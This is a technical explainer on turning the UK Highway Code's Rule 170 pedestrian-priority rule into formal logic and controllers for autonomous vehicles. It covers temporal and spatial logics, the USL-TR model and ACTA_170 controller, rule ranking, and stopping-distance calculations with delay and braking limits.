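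Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities such as speed and distance. A rule could then require the car to stay at least two metres from the pedestrian at all times, or □(distance ≥ 2 m). STL can also measure how well a car satisfies a rule, a quantity called robustness. For this rule, robustness is the smallest distance during the manoeuvre minus two metres. A car whose closest distance is 2.6 metres scores +0.6, and one whose closest distance is 1.5 metres scores −0.5. Engineers can use the score to find manoeuvres that only just satisfy the rule, and can design a controller to increase it.

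### Writing the current British rule

Since 2022, the British rule has also covered people who are waiting to cross. For an ego vehicle E and a pedestrian p, one possible formula is:

□ ( turning(E) ∧ meets(E, p) ∧ (crossing(p) ∨ waiting(p)) → (¬enter(E, p) W released(p)) )

In words, if the car is turning, its path meets the pedestrian's, and the pedestrian is crossing or waiting, then the car must not enter the pedestrian's path until it is released from the duty. W is a weaker version of "until" that does not require the release ever to happen. With the ordinary version, a car that waited for someone who never finished crossing would break the rule.

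Each term also needs a test. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Term | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Turning | The car's route enters the side road, and the car is within 30 m of it |
| Meets | The car's route overlaps the strip of road the pedestrian would walk across |
| Crossing | Any part of the pedestrian is on the road |
| Waiting | For at least 0.5 s, the pedestrian has been on the pavement within 1 m of the kerb and has not been moving away |
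| Enter | The front of the car moves into the strip |
| Released | The pedestrian has cleared the car's path, has left the kerb area, or has stayed on the pavement for 4 s while the car stood still |

"Meets" leaves out people whose path the car will never reach. "Waiting" does not depend on gaze, so it includes blind pedestrians. It also includes people chatting at the corner, but the four-second limit stops the car from waiting for them indefinitely.

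This limit is harder to program than it seems. If the release applied only while the car was stationary, the duty to give way would return as soon as the car moved, and the car would have to stop again. The release therefore has to continue after the car moves off, but the software must cancel it if the pedestrian steps into the road.

Under the formula, the car must also make an emergency stop if someone reaches the kerb when it is very close. An engineer could prevent this by starting the duty to waiting pedestrians only if the car has room to stop gently, at 2 m/s². Such a stop takes about 12 metres from 7 m/s and 25 metres from 10 m/s, ignoring the brake delay. A faster car would therefore be excused more often. To avoid rewarding speed, the engineer would need another rule limiting how fast the car may approach the turn.

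### Using language models to translate traffic rules

Translating a whole traffic code by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) used language models to translate traffic rules into MTL. They built a set of 50 rules, mostly from German law and the Vienna Convention, and wrote a correct formula for each. They gave the models two worked examples, a list of operators and the names of the available terms.

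GPT-4 translated 72.91% of the rules correctly when the examples included step-by-step reasoning, and 43.75% when they did not. These percentages match 35 and 21 correct answers out of 48, which suggests that the researchers excluded the two rules used as examples. GPT-4's formulas always followed the grammar of MTL. Its most common mistake was using the wrong logical connective, such as "and" instead of "or", and its second most common was using the wrong term. A wrong connective can produce a valid formula for a different rule, so the researchers intended a person to check the output.

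The version of GPT-4 they used dates from March 2023, and current models would probably do much better. But scores on this set can be misleading. One of its rules requires a car to give way if a pedestrian is "crossing the street" at a roundabout or junction. The researchers' own formula instead uses a term for being at a pedestrian crossing, which could include someone standing on the pavement. A model could get full marks for matching this formula even though it changes the rule's meaning. Even if the translation were perfect, someone would still have to define what counts as waiting.

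### When rules conflict

A set of formulas can be impossible to satisfy even if each one is reasonable. Esterle and colleagues found an example in German law. Traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has priority over traffic joining it, but when a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let vehicles merge in turn. The regulations do not list either rule as an exception to the other.

One solution is to rank the rules. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of ranking keeping distance from pedestrians above staying in lane, and staying in lane above obeying the speed limit. A car could then cross a lane marking to avoid getting too close to a pedestrian.

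Censi and colleagues proposed a more developed version, the "rulebook". As Salem and colleagues describe it, each rule has a place in a hierarchy and a measure of how badly a manoeuvre breaks it. The best manoeuvre is the one that conflicts least with the rules, given their ranking.

Suppose an AV has four rules, in this order:

1. Do not hit anyone.
2. Give way to people in the road.
3. Do not brake harder than 4 m/s².
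4. Give way to people waiting at the kerb.

The car is travelling at 7 m/s when a pedestrian comes into view five metres ahead, and stopping in that distance requires braking at 4.9 m/s². If the person is in the road, the car brakes hard, because rule 2 outranks rule 3. If the person is at the kerb, the car can continue with care, because rule 3 outranks rule 4. British driving examiners treat the two cases similarly. If rules 3 and 4 swapped places, the car would brake hard for the person at the kerb as well.

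The law gives only limited help with the order. Esterle and colleagues suggest separating rules that a car must never break from those it may break in an emergency, much like the difference between "must" and "should". But at an unmarked British side road, the duties to people in the road and people at the kerb are both "should" rules, so this distinction would not separate them.

The right ranking may also depend on the situation. Braking hard for someone at the kerb is more reasonable on an empty street than with a van close behind. A later version of the rulebook takes the situation into account, but Salem and colleagues point out that it still relies on assumptions about which ranking is appropriate. They argue that developers should document those assumptions when they design the car.

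## A controller for Rule 170 in a spatial logic

Linear temporal logic describes the order of events but not where they happen. A formula can require a car to give way whenever someone is crossing, but it can't express that the person is 18 metres ahead in the lane the car is about to enter. A controller also needs that distance, because it has to start braking while there is still room to stop.

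Schwammberger and Alves designed Urban Spatial Logic for Traffic Rules (USL-TR), a language for statements about who occupies which stretch of road, and used its formulas as guards in a small controller for Rule 170. Their logic belongs to a family that began with motorways. Wang, Xu and Ji (2024), in *Traffic Scenario Logic*, trace the family back to a 2011 logic for one-way traffic. A 2013 version added oncoming traffic and lengths, and a 2016 version, Urban Multi-lane Spatial Logic (UMLSL), added junctions. UMLSL could not represent pedestrians or traffic signs, so Schwammberger and Alves had to extend it to write down the rule.

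### Lanes, crossings and reservations

USL-TR divides the road network into segments. A lane segment is one lane of a road between two junctions, and a crossing segment is a piece of a junction. In the basic model, four two-lane roads meet at a junction made of four crossing segments arranged in a square.

Positions on a lane segment are continuous, so a car can be 41.3 metres along it. A car on any part of a crossing segment, however, occupies the whole segment. *Imperfect Knowledge in Autonomous Urban Traffic Manoeuvres* (Schwammberger, 2017) explains that a crossing segment can't have a single driving direction, as a lane does, because cars change direction as they turn.

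A directed graph shows which segment a car may enter next, and each car follows a path through it. In one example, a car turning right drives from lane 6 through crossing segments c₃, c₂ and c₁ into lane 1. A left turn in Britain would need only one crossing segment.

Each car has reservations and claims. A reservation is the space the car is using now, including the distance it would need to brake to a halt, so it grows with speed. A claim is the space the car intends to use next, and works much like a turn signal. In Schwammberger's 2017 model, two cars violate the safety condition as soon as one enters the other's braking distance, even if they never touch. Two cars that satisfy the condition should therefore still satisfy it if one has to make an emergency stop.

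A traffic snapshot records the road network and every car's path, position, reservations and claims at one moment. The snapshot changes when time passes and the cars move, or when a car makes or withdraws a claim.

USL-TR adds a flag and a record of static objects to the snapshot. The flag distinguishes AVs from other road users, such as cyclists and human drivers, and can change during a journey, for example when a person takes over the driving. The record includes the objects' positions. One function places an object on a segment and another removes it.

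### The view from the car

A car only needs to consider the traffic near it, so the logic evaluates formulas over a limited view. The view of the ego vehicle E consists of a set of virtual lanes and an interval that determines how far the view extends ahead of and behind E.

The virtual lanes straighten out the car's route. For the right turn above, lane 6, the three crossing segments and lane 1 become one straight lane. "Ahead" therefore means ahead along the route. If the car is turning into a side road, someone crossing that road is ahead of it, but someone crossing the main road beyond the junction isn't in its lane. This excludes pedestrians the car will never reach, a case that a literal reading of the Highway Code leaves unclear.

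Formulas describe the view with a few basic terms. The term re(E) is true of a stretch of road that E has reserved, *free* is true of an empty stretch, *cs* is true of a crossing segment, and ℓ is the length of the stretch.

The chop operator, written ⌢, describes consecutive stretches of road. The formula φ₁ ⌢ φ₂ is true of a stretch if it can be cut so that φ₁ is true of the first part and φ₂ of the second. For example, re(E) ⌢ *free* means there is free road directly in front of E's reservation. A vertical version of the operator describes adjacent lanes, which is useful for describing a car changing lanes.

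Angle brackets mean "somewhere in the view". With these parts, the earlier logic could already test whether a junction was near:

ca(E) ≡ ⟨ re(E) ⌢ (*free* ∧ ℓ < d_c ∧ ¬*cs*) ⌢ *cs* ⟩

In words, E's reservation is followed somewhere in the view by a free stretch shorter than d_c that is not part of a junction, and then by a junction.

### A pedestrian without size

Schwammberger and Alves model pedestrians, like stop signs, as static objects, which are points with no length. They acknowledge that this may seem unusual for a pedestrian, but their road network has no pavements, and they judged that adding pavements would be difficult.

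In their example, a pedestrian is crossing a road made up of lanes 2 and 3:

obj(ped) = {(2, 90), (3, 90)}

The function obj lists every position the object occupies. The first number in each pair is the lane and the second is the position along it, so the pedestrian is at position 90 on both lane 2 and lane 3. If both lanes are measured from the same end of the road, the two points lie opposite each other and form a line across it. This line is the virtual crosswalk, which takes up the full width of the road while the person is crossing.

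The pedestrian needs a point on each lane because the chop operator works along one lane at a time. If the car were in lane 2 and a person walking in lane 3 had a point only on lane 3, no cut along lane 2 would produce a stretch containing the person. A formula about a pedestrian ahead would then be false until the person reached the car's lane. With a point on both lanes, the formula is true as soon as the person is anywhere in the road. On a two-lane street this matches Washington's law and is stricter than Oregon's.

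The model doesn't record how far across the road the person has walked, or in which direction. It also can't distinguish between two people who follow one another along the same line, because both have the pairs (2, 90) and (3, 90) and a set can hold each pair only once. When the first person reaches the pavement and the software removes the pairs, the second person disappears from the snapshot as well. Giving each person a separate identifier would prevent this.

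### The pedestrian-ahead check

The condition for giving way, pa(E), is a small change to the formula for a junction ahead:

pa(E) ≡ ⟨ re(E) ⌢ (*free* ∧ ℓ < d_p) ⌢ ob(Ped) ⟩

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⟨ … ⟩ | Somewhere in E's view, the following is true |
| re(E) | There is a stretch that E has reserved |
| ⌢ | Directly after it comes |
| *free* ∧ ℓ < d_p | an empty stretch shorter than the trigger distance d_p |
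| ⌢ | and directly after that comes |
| ob(Ped) | a point where there is a pedestrian |

Whether pa(E) is true can depend on what the reservation includes. Suppose d_p is 20 metres and a car 4.5 metres long is driving along lane 2 at 7 m/s towards the pedestrian at position 90. The car's rear is at position 64 and its front is at 68.5. If the reservation included only the body of the car, the free stretch would be 21.5 metres long and pa(E) would be false. If the reservation also includes a braking distance of 3.5 metres, it ends at position 72, so the free stretch is 18 metres long and pa(E) is true.

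The second reading is probably right, because USL-TR takes its reservations from the earlier logic. d_p is then a margin on top of the braking distance, whereas on the first reading it has to cover the whole stopping distance.

Distances are less exact inside a junction. Once the reservation reaches a crossing segment, it extends to the far edge of that segment. The end of the reservation can therefore jump forward by a few metres, and pa(E) may become true slightly early. This error is on the safe side for a car turning towards a pedestrian.

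### The controller ACTA_170

The controller is an automotive-controlling timed automaton (ACTA), a timed automaton that can use spatial formulas as guards and carry out driving actions when it changes state. ACTA_170 has two states, q₀ and q₁, and works as follows:

1. In q₀, the car drives normally.
2. When pa(E) becomes true, the controller moves to q₁ and the car decelerates at rate *a*.
3. The controller stays in q₁ for as long as pa(E) is true.
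4. When pa(E) becomes false, the car accelerates at rate *a* and the controller returns to q₀.

In the side-road scene, the person steps off the kerb and the software places a virtual crosswalk across the side road. The car, which is starting its turn, comes within the trigger distance and brakes. When the person reaches the other pavement, the software removes the crosswalk and the car accelerates into the side road.

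Schwammberger and Alves assume that "a is large enough so that the car can decelerate timely" and stop before it reaches the pedestrian. This assumption covers all the physics of giving way. The right value of *a* depends on the car's speed, its brake delay and d_p, but the controller does not calculate *a* from them.

The same *a* sets how fast the car accelerates when it pulls away. If *a* were 7 m/s², enough for an emergency stop on a dry road, the car would leave the crossing with an acceleration that would take it from rest to 100 km/h in four seconds. A real system would use separate values for braking and acceleration. The researchers present ACTA_170 as a very abstract model, meant to show how a controller can use their formulas.

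### Safe gaps and the rest of Rule 170

The older Rule 170 also required drivers to watch out for other road users, look all around before emerging, and wait for a safe gap. Schwammberger and Alves wrote a formula for each part. They define a safe gap as a free stretch at least as long as the car:

sg(E) ≡ *free* ∧ ℓ ≥ size_E

To enter a junction, the car needs such a gap on the junction itself:

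sg_I(E) ≡ ⟨ (re(E) ∧ ¬*cs*) ⌢ (*free* ∧ ¬*cs*) ⌢ (sg(E) ∧ *cs*) ⟩

This describes a car that has not yet reached the junction, with free road ahead and then enough free space on the junction for the car to fit.

The formula measures only the length of a gap, whereas a human driver usually thinks of a gap as the time before the next car arrives. The formula is therefore true even if a lorry is about to enter the space at 15 m/s. A separate formula, the potential collision check pc(c), covers this case. It is true if the ego vehicle's claim overlaps the reservation or claim of another road user c, and the ego vehicle then withdraws its claim and waits.

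Schwammberger and Alves intend the collision check to cover cyclists and human drivers as well as AVs. However, they redefine re(c) so that it is true only for AVs, and introduce a new term, ru(c), for other road users' reservations. The check uses re(c) but not ru(c), so, read literally, it would miss a cyclist who is already on the junction. Adding ru(c) would fix the problem.

The researchers express the duty to look around before emerging as a combination of three conditions: there is a safe gap on the road after the junction, there is no potential collision, and pa(E) is false. The pedestrian check therefore makes the car slow down and also stops it from leaving the junction while someone is crossing ahead.

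### The Digital Highway Code

The two researchers see USL-TR as a step towards a Digital Highway Code, a version of the traffic rules that machines can read and engineers can check. In a presentation for the company FiveAI, Whiteside (2019) similarly called for a digital highway code that was "formal, but inspectable" and broadly consistent with the conventional code.

*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* sets out a method with several stages. Once engineers have a diagram of a rule's actions and choices, they add USL-TR formulas for the spatial conditions and clocks for the timing, which produces a timed automaton. For Rule 170, the automaton has four locations:

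| Location | Situation | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | Away from the junction | The car is closer to the junction than d_c |
| L₁ | At the junction | No potential collision and no pedestrian ahead |
| L₂ | Checking for a safe gap | The same conditions, and a safe gap on the junction |
| L₃ | On the junction | None, as this is the last location |

If any condition fails at L₂, the car goes back to L₁ and starts the checks again. Transitions in a standard timed automaton take no time, so a clock, x, makes the check last between t₁ and t₂ units of time. The researchers give no values for t₁ and t₂. If the check took half a second, a car still moving at 7 m/s would cover 3.5 metres. The automaton repeats the pedestrian check before the car enters, so it would detect someone who stepped out during that half-second.

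This newer automaton determines when the car may enter the junction, whereas ACTA_170 determines when it slows down. The newer automaton has no braking action, because the researchers left the car's actions abstract, and it does not check for pedestrians after L₃. If someone steps into the side road once the car is on the junction, only a controller like ACTA_170 can respond, so a car would need both.

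Using pa(E) as a condition for entry also means that the trigger distance d_p must reach across the junction. A right turn passes over three crossing segments, which might add up to ten metres or more. If d_p is too short, the car can enter while someone is crossing its exit and then have to stop in the path of oncoming traffic.

The next planned stage is verification. The researchers plan to run the automata for several rules together in the model checker UPPAAL and look for conflicts, such as a red light that forbids a turn and a green arrow that allows it. They also plan to turn the automata into agents. A guard from the Rule 170 automaton would become a plan such as "if there is no potential collision and no pedestrian ahead, check for a safe gap". The method is at an early stage, and the researchers list several unsolved problems. Some rules, such as the ban on looking at a phone, have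 no meaning for an AV. Others can fail, for example when graffiti covers a sign, and the car then needs another plan so that it doesn't stop forever.

### Four difficult cases

Schwammberger and Alves do not apply ACTA_170 to examples where giving way is difficult. The four cases below are hypothetical, and their outcomes follow from the published definitions rather than from experiments.

**A person appears inside the stopping distance.** The car is travelling at 7 m/s when someone steps into the road three metres in front of it. Even with no brake delay, stopping in time would take a deceleration of 8.2 m/s². This is slightly more than most cars can manage, so the assumption about *a* is false.

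The outcome depends on what the reservation includes. If it includes only the car's body, pa(E) becomes true and the controller brakes. Braking at 7 m/s², the car hits the person at about 2.6 m/s. If the reservation also includes 3.5 metres of braking distance, the person is now inside it. The formula requires a free stretch between the reservation and the pedestrian, so pa(E) is false and the controller never brakes.

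The same thing can happen after the car has started to brake. If it slows too gently, the end of its reservation may reach the pedestrian while the car is still moving. At that point pa(E) becomes false and the controller accelerates. This can't happen while *a* is large enough, but a controller should not speed up towards a person because an assumption about its brakes was wrong. One solution is to extend the check:

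pa(E) ∨ ⟨ re(E) ⌢ ob(Ped) ⟩

The second part is true when the pedestrian is inside the reservation or exactly at its end. A real car would also have an emergency braking system that doesn't depend on this formula.

**A person is hidden behind another car.** Suppose first that another car has stopped for the pedestrian and the ego vehicle is behind it in the same lane. The other car's reservation lies between the ego vehicle and the pedestrian, so the stretch between them isn't free and pa(E) is false. ACTA_170 would therefore let the ego vehicle drive on. The earlier logic assumes that every car also has a distance controller, which would keep the ego vehicle from hitting the car in front. An engineer who combined the two controllers would have to make sure the command to brake always took precedence.

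The formal snapshot contains every object, whether or not the car can detect it, so pa(E) can be true even when the pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van. In a real car, perception software has to fill in the snapshot, and it can't include a pedestrian it hasn't detected. Schwammberger's 2017 paper does consider cars with limited knowledge, but the missing information is the braking distance of other cars, which the ego vehicle obtains by exchanging radio messages with them. This method can't reveal a hidden pedestrian, who has no transmitter to reply with.

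Schwammberger and Alves used the older wording of Rule 170, which leaves out people waiting at the kerb. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* still uses that wording in 2022. In the same year, *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* quotes the new rule, which includes people "waiting to cross", but the check it derives for the simulator still tests whether a pedestrian is in the road.

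The spatial model can partly handle the new rule. Schwammberger and Alves describe the virtual crosswalk as appearing whenever a pedestrian wishes to cross, so the software could place one for somebody still on the pavement, and ACTA_170 would give way to that person without any change. But another part of the system would have to determine who wishes to cross, which is the most difficult part of the current rule. Once the software has placed the crosswalk, the model represents a person at the kerb and a person in the middle of the road in the same way, so the car would have to brake equally hard for both.

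If someone stands at the kerb talking to a friend and the software has placed a virtual crosswalk for them, the formula pa(E) stays true and the controller stays in q₁. The car waits for as long as the person stays there, because ACTA_170 has no time limit.

The controller could use a clock to limit how long the car waits, but it would first need a separate term for the pavement. The model doesn't record whether a person is on the pavement or in the road, so a rule that let the controller leave q₁ after the car had been stationary for four seconds, for example, would also release the car towards somebody standing in front of it.

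### What the researchers proved

The older logic does come with safety proofs, which concern collisions between cars. The property is:

Safe(ego) ≡ ¬∃c: c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨ re(ego) ∧ re(c) ⟩

Safety means that no other car's reservation ever overlaps the ego vehicle's. The proofs cover motorways, country roads and urban junctions. They assume that every car has the specified controllers, including a distance controller that slows the car when the one ahead brakes. For junctions, Schwammberger (2020) proved in *Distributed controllers for provably safe, live and fair autonomous car manoeuvres* that the crossing controllers avoid collisions. She also used UPPAAL to examine liveness, which here means that a car eventually gets across, and fairness, which means that cars don't jump the queue.

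None of this extends to pedestrians. A pedestrian in USL-TR is a point without a reservation, so a car could hit a pedestrian at position 90 on lane 2 and Safe(ego) would remain true. The proofs also assume that every car follows the same protocol, which people on foot don't. Schwammberger's 2017 paper explicitly excludes cases in which people enter a car's safety envelope, and refers readers to a different method that calculates everywhere other road users could reach.

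Schwammberger and Alves proved nothing about stopping for Rule 170, and they don't claim to. They aimed to extend the logic as little as possible without limiting it to British traffic.

USL-TR could express at least a basic safety property for pedestrians, such as:

¬⟨ re(E) ⌢ ob(Ped) ⌢ re(E) ⟩

To prove that no pedestrian is ever inside the car's reservation, researchers would need to restrict where a new pedestrian can appear. At present, the function that places objects can put a pedestrian a metre in front of a moving car, where no controller could keep them out of the reservation. A realistic restriction would depend on how fast people walk and where the car's sensors can detect them, so researchers would need a model in which pedestrians move.

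Schwammberger and Alves plan to give static objects a size, which would let them model a crosswalk properly, and to add the roadside to the road network. Pedestrians could then be modelled as a special kind of road user that can walk along the pavement. The researchers also plan to add the spatial formulas to the agent that Alves, Dennis and Fisher had already checked, and to test the result in the driving simulator CARLA.

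The corroborative approach offers a useful way to choose those tests, which is to run simulations at the limits of what the formal proof assumes. For ACTA_170, this would mean simulating pedestrians who appear at distances where *a* is only just large enough, and then slightly closer.

### Later work

Since 2022, researchers have developed the spatial logics further, but mostly for cars. *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic* (Bischopink, 2023) uses a version for motorways that adds timing to the spatial formulas. *Formal Verification of Strategies for Autonomous Driving* (Hamarneh, 2023) uses UMLSL to turn traffic into a game, in order to compare the players' driving strategies, for example by energy use. The players are "for simplicity only cars". *It's Safe to Play While Driving* (Schwammberger and Hamarneh, 2025) continues the move from spatial logic to traffic games.

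Wang and colleagues criticise earlier logics, including USL-TR, for dividing roads into segments or grid squares. They argue that the exact segment often doesn't matter, but the order of the vehicles within it does. Their own logic records whether one vehicle is ahead of, level with or behind another, and it can represent road layouts from the standard map format OpenDRIVE. They use it to generate test scenarios. The logic doesn't cover pedestrians, whom they leave to future work. Adding them would take more than a new type of object, because the logic has no distances and so no equivalent of ℓ < d_p.

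The logic in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) would be easier to adapt. It divides the road into a grid and combines spatial operators such as "front" and "left" with the temporal operators "next" and "until". The paper also presents algorithms that check formulas automatically, and tests them on scenarios such as following, overtaking and crossing an intersection. Although the paper focuses on highway driving, a formula in this logic could easily state that a pedestrian is in one of the three squares in front of the car. Because the logic also describes time, the pedestrian could move from square to square while crossing the road, unlike the static object in USL-TR.

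Other researchers have formalised traffic rules without this kind of spatial model. *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic* (2024) uses the Highway Code as its example. Its logic allows an AV to reason about events without knowing when they will end, which would suit a driver waiting for a pedestrian. *How Far can We Go?* (Rakow, Becker and colleagues, 2025) examines how well Traffic Sequence Charts, a visual language for traffic situations, can capture traffic rules. Schwammberger and Alves had suggested combining these charts with USL-TR.

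*Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) also simulates a controller at a crosswalk, with a pedestrian whose behaviour is uncertain. The car must never be on the crosswalk while a pedestrian is there, and must eventually reach its destination. The simulation assigns a penalty of 8 to hitting the pedestrian and limits how much risk the car can accept. With limits of 0.1, 1 and 5, the car stopped before the crosswalk, and it stopped closer to it as the limit rose. With a limit of 10, it hit the pedestrian, probably because the limit was higher than the penalty for a collision, so even a certain collision was acceptable. ACTA_170 has no risk limit, but the choice of d_p and *a* similarly affects how close the car comes to the person.

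## How early the car must brake

The controller ACTA_170 starts to give way when a pedestrian is closer than the trigger distance d_p, and it relies on a deceleration *a* that is "large enough". Whether d_p and *a* are sufficient depends on the car's stopping distance, which is the distance it covers during the brake delay and while braking to a halt.

### The stopping condition

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb just as the car comes within d_p. During the brake delay τ, the car continues at speed v and covers a distance of v·τ. It then brakes at a constant rate a and stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v/2 × v/a, or v²/(2a). The car should also stop a small margin m short of the pedestrian's path. To stop in time, it therefore needs:

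d_p ≥ v·τ + v²/(2a) + m

If the person has been in the road for a while, the car may have detected them before it reaches the trigger distance, so part of the delay has already passed. Using the full delay also covers a person who has only just appeared.

With a brake delay of 0.5 seconds, the car in the side-road scene, travelling at 7 m/s, covers 3.5 metres before the brakes take effect. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes another 12.25 metres, so the car needs 15.75 metres to stop. The table gives the same calculation, with no margin added, for harder braking and for a car travelling at 30 mph.

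| Deceleration | Stopping distance from 7 m/s | Stopping distance from 13.4 m/s (30 mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² (gentle) | 15.75 m | 51.6 m |
| 5 m/s² (firm) | 8.4 m | 24.7 m |
| 8 m/s² (emergency stop, dry road) | 6.6 m | 17.9 m |

The faster car's gentle stop is more than three times as long, although its speed is less than double, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The Highway Code gives a stopping distance for human drivers of 23 metres at 30 mph, with 9 metres covered while thinking and 14 while braking. That corresponds to a delay of about 0.7 seconds and a deceleration of 6.4 m/s².

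The same formula appears in *Hermes Seal* (2026), which describes a way for a car to prove that it is keeping a safe distance without revealing its speed or location. The paper applies the formula to a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. The car travels 13.41 metres during a one-second reaction time and another 12.22 metres while braking, which implies a deceleration of about 7.4 m/s².

Rearranging the condition gives the smallest deceleration that is "large enough" when the pedestrian is a distance d away:

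a ≥ v²/(2(d − m − v·τ))

A car travelling at 7 m/s must brake at 3.8 m/s² to stop, with no margin, for a pedestrian ten metres away. Most passengers would notice this braking, but it is well within the car's ability. Stopping for a pedestrian five metres away requires 16 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can manage. If the pedestrian is 3.5 metres away or less, the car cannot stop in time because it reaches them before the brakes take effect.

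The condition also means that a fixed trigger distance is safe only up to a certain speed:

v_max = √(a²τ² + 2a(d_p − m)) − aτ

With d_p set at 20 metres, no margin and the same half-second delay, the car can stop in time from at most 8 m/s with gentle braking, 11.9 m/s with firm braking and 14.3 m/s with an emergency stop. A controller that always brakes at 2 m/s² would stop in time in the side-road scene, but on a 30 mph road it would reach the pedestrian at about 11 m/s, or 40 km/h.

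These limits apply if the car's reservation in the spatial logic includes only its body. If the reservation also includes the braking distance, 20 metres is plenty at any urban speed, but the reservation must be based on a deceleration the car can achieve.

Other verified controllers have used fixed distances. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, points out that an earlier project assumed a safe distance of five metres between cars, a rule of thumb with no guarantee behind it. Five metres would be enough to stop for a stationary pedestrian only at speeds up to 5.8 m/s, even with a half-second delay and emergency braking. Rizaldi instead derived a formula for the safe distance between two cars and proved it correct in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

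### Where the delay comes from

Half a second is convenient for examples, but it may be too short for some real systems. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports how long the software on a full-size vehicle took from receiving sensor data to making a planning decision. The vehicle ran Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system.

| Computing delay | Time | Distance covered at 7 m/s |
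|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.32 s | 2.2 m |
| Average | 0.52 s | 3.7 m |
| 99th percentile | 1.04 s | 7.3 m |
| Longest | 1.42 s | 9.9 m |

The average delay already takes up the whole half-second, not counting the time to capture the sensor data and operate the brakes. If an engineer set the trigger distance at 6.6 metres because the car can stop in that distance with a half-second delay, then in about the slowest 1% of cases the car would reach the pedestrian before its software had decided to brake. A safety calculation therefore needs an upper limit on the delay rather than the average.

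On average, 0.37 of the 0.52 seconds of delay was spent passing messages between parts of the software, not recognising pedestrians or planning a path. The researchers estimate that their faster message system would save 0.23 seconds if every part used it, in which time a car at 7 m/s travels 1.6 metres. These figures come from one vehicle and a March 2024 version of Autoware, so commercial driverless taxis may react considerably faster.

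Delay also affects driving as a whole. *SWIFT* (2026) delayed the commands of an AV in the driving simulator CARLA. The AV's driving score fell from 75.6 with a delay of 0.1 seconds to 50.2 with 0.5 seconds and 11.3 with 1 second, at which point it successfully completed fewer than 1% of its routes. It also made decisions less often as the delay grew, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop was due to acting late.

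Brake force also takes time to build up. If it rises steadily from zero to its full value, the extra distance is almost exactly the car's speed multiplied by half the build-up time. A build-up of 0.3 seconds adds about one metre at 7 m/s. An engineer can include this delay in τ by adding half the build-up time. Adding together Autoware's average computing delay, half the interval between scans of a lidar that scans ten times a second, and half of this build-up time gives a τ of about 0.7 seconds. An emergency stop from 7 m/s would then take 8.1 metres instead of 6.6.

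Calculating the stopping distance from the car's peak deceleration instead of its average gives too short a distance. *OSC2Runner* (2026) compares the simple formula with stops in a detailed physics simulation. In an emergency stop from 80 km/h, the simulated car's deceleration peaked at 12 m/s². The formula predicts 20.6 metres at that rate, but the car took 28.3 metres, an average deceleration of 8.7 m/s². In another test, the formula predicted 70.5 metres and the car took 125.4. The formula was much more accurate for a smooth stop limited to 2.5 m/s², predicting 98.7 metres when the car took 95.2. Few ordinary cars could reach 12 m/s² on a real road, so the comparison is more useful as a warning about peak values than as a guide to stopping distances.

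### How hard the car can brake

Friction between the tyres and the road limits how hard a car can brake. On a level road, the greatest possible deceleration is roughly the friction coefficient multiplied by 9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity. Dry asphalt typically has a coefficient of 0.8, which allows about 8 m/s². Wet asphalt might have a coefficient of 0.5, which allows about 5 m/s², though this varies a lot with the surface and the depth of water. On ice the coefficient can be 0.1 or lower.

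Braking at 1 m/s², the car in the scene would need 28 metres to stop from 7 m/s and more than 96 metres from 30 mph. The Highway Code warns that stopping distances at least double in the wet and can be ten times greater on ice.

On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes. A 10% gradient reduces the deceleration from a given brake force by about 1 m/s². In an emergency stop, this makes a modest difference, cutting deceleration from 8 m/s² to 7. But if the software applies the brake force for a gentle stop at 2 m/s² and ignores the slope, the car slows at only 1 m/s² and its braking distance doubles. A controller can correct this by measuring the car's deceleration and braking harder, as long as the tyres have grip to spare.

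Passengers and luggage have a similar effect. If a car weighs 1,800 kg and its passengers weigh 400 kg, a brake force that would slow the empty car at 2 m/s² slows the loaded car at 1.6 m/s². In an emergency stop, extra weight usually matters less because it also presses the tyres harder against the road. Worn tyres matter most in the wet because their tread has less room to carry water away.

An AV can measure its speed and the slope, and can estimate its weight from how it responds to the throttle. Friction is much harder to estimate in advance. The car measures grip by using it, and gentle driving uses very little, so the car may not detect a patch of ice or wet leaves in front of the pedestrian until it brakes hard.

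### The cost of braking hard

If emergency braking always worked, a car could brake at the last possible moment and still satisfy the stopping condition. In the scene, it could drive at 7 m/s until it was 6.6 metres from the pedestrian. Passengers would dislike this, and the pedestrian could not tell that the car was going to stop.

Hard braking also makes a rear-end collision more likely. Suppose a human driver is following the AV at 7 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and then brakes at 5 m/s². To avoid hitting the AV, the driver needs a gap of about 12 metres if the AV brakes at 8 m/s², but less than four metres if it brakes at 2 m/s².

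An AV therefore needs at least two trigger distances. At 7 m/s, it should normally begin a gentle stop about 16 metres from the pedestrian, plus the margin. The emergency distance of 6.6 metres is for people who appear too late for a gentle stop, or for when the gentle stop goes wrong. ACTA_170 has only one d_p and one *a*, so it can represent either kind of stop but not both.

### Why a proof needs the worst braking

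A safety proof has to use the lowest deceleration that the brakes and road are sure to provide. Suppose an engineer sets the trigger distance at 6.6 metres, expecting 8 m/s², but the road is wet and the car manages only 4 m/s². The car reaches the pedestrian at 4.9 m/s, or 18 km/h, with half its original kinetic energy. If the engineer had planned for 4 m/s² and the road had turned out dry, the car would have started braking earlier than necessary and could have eased off.

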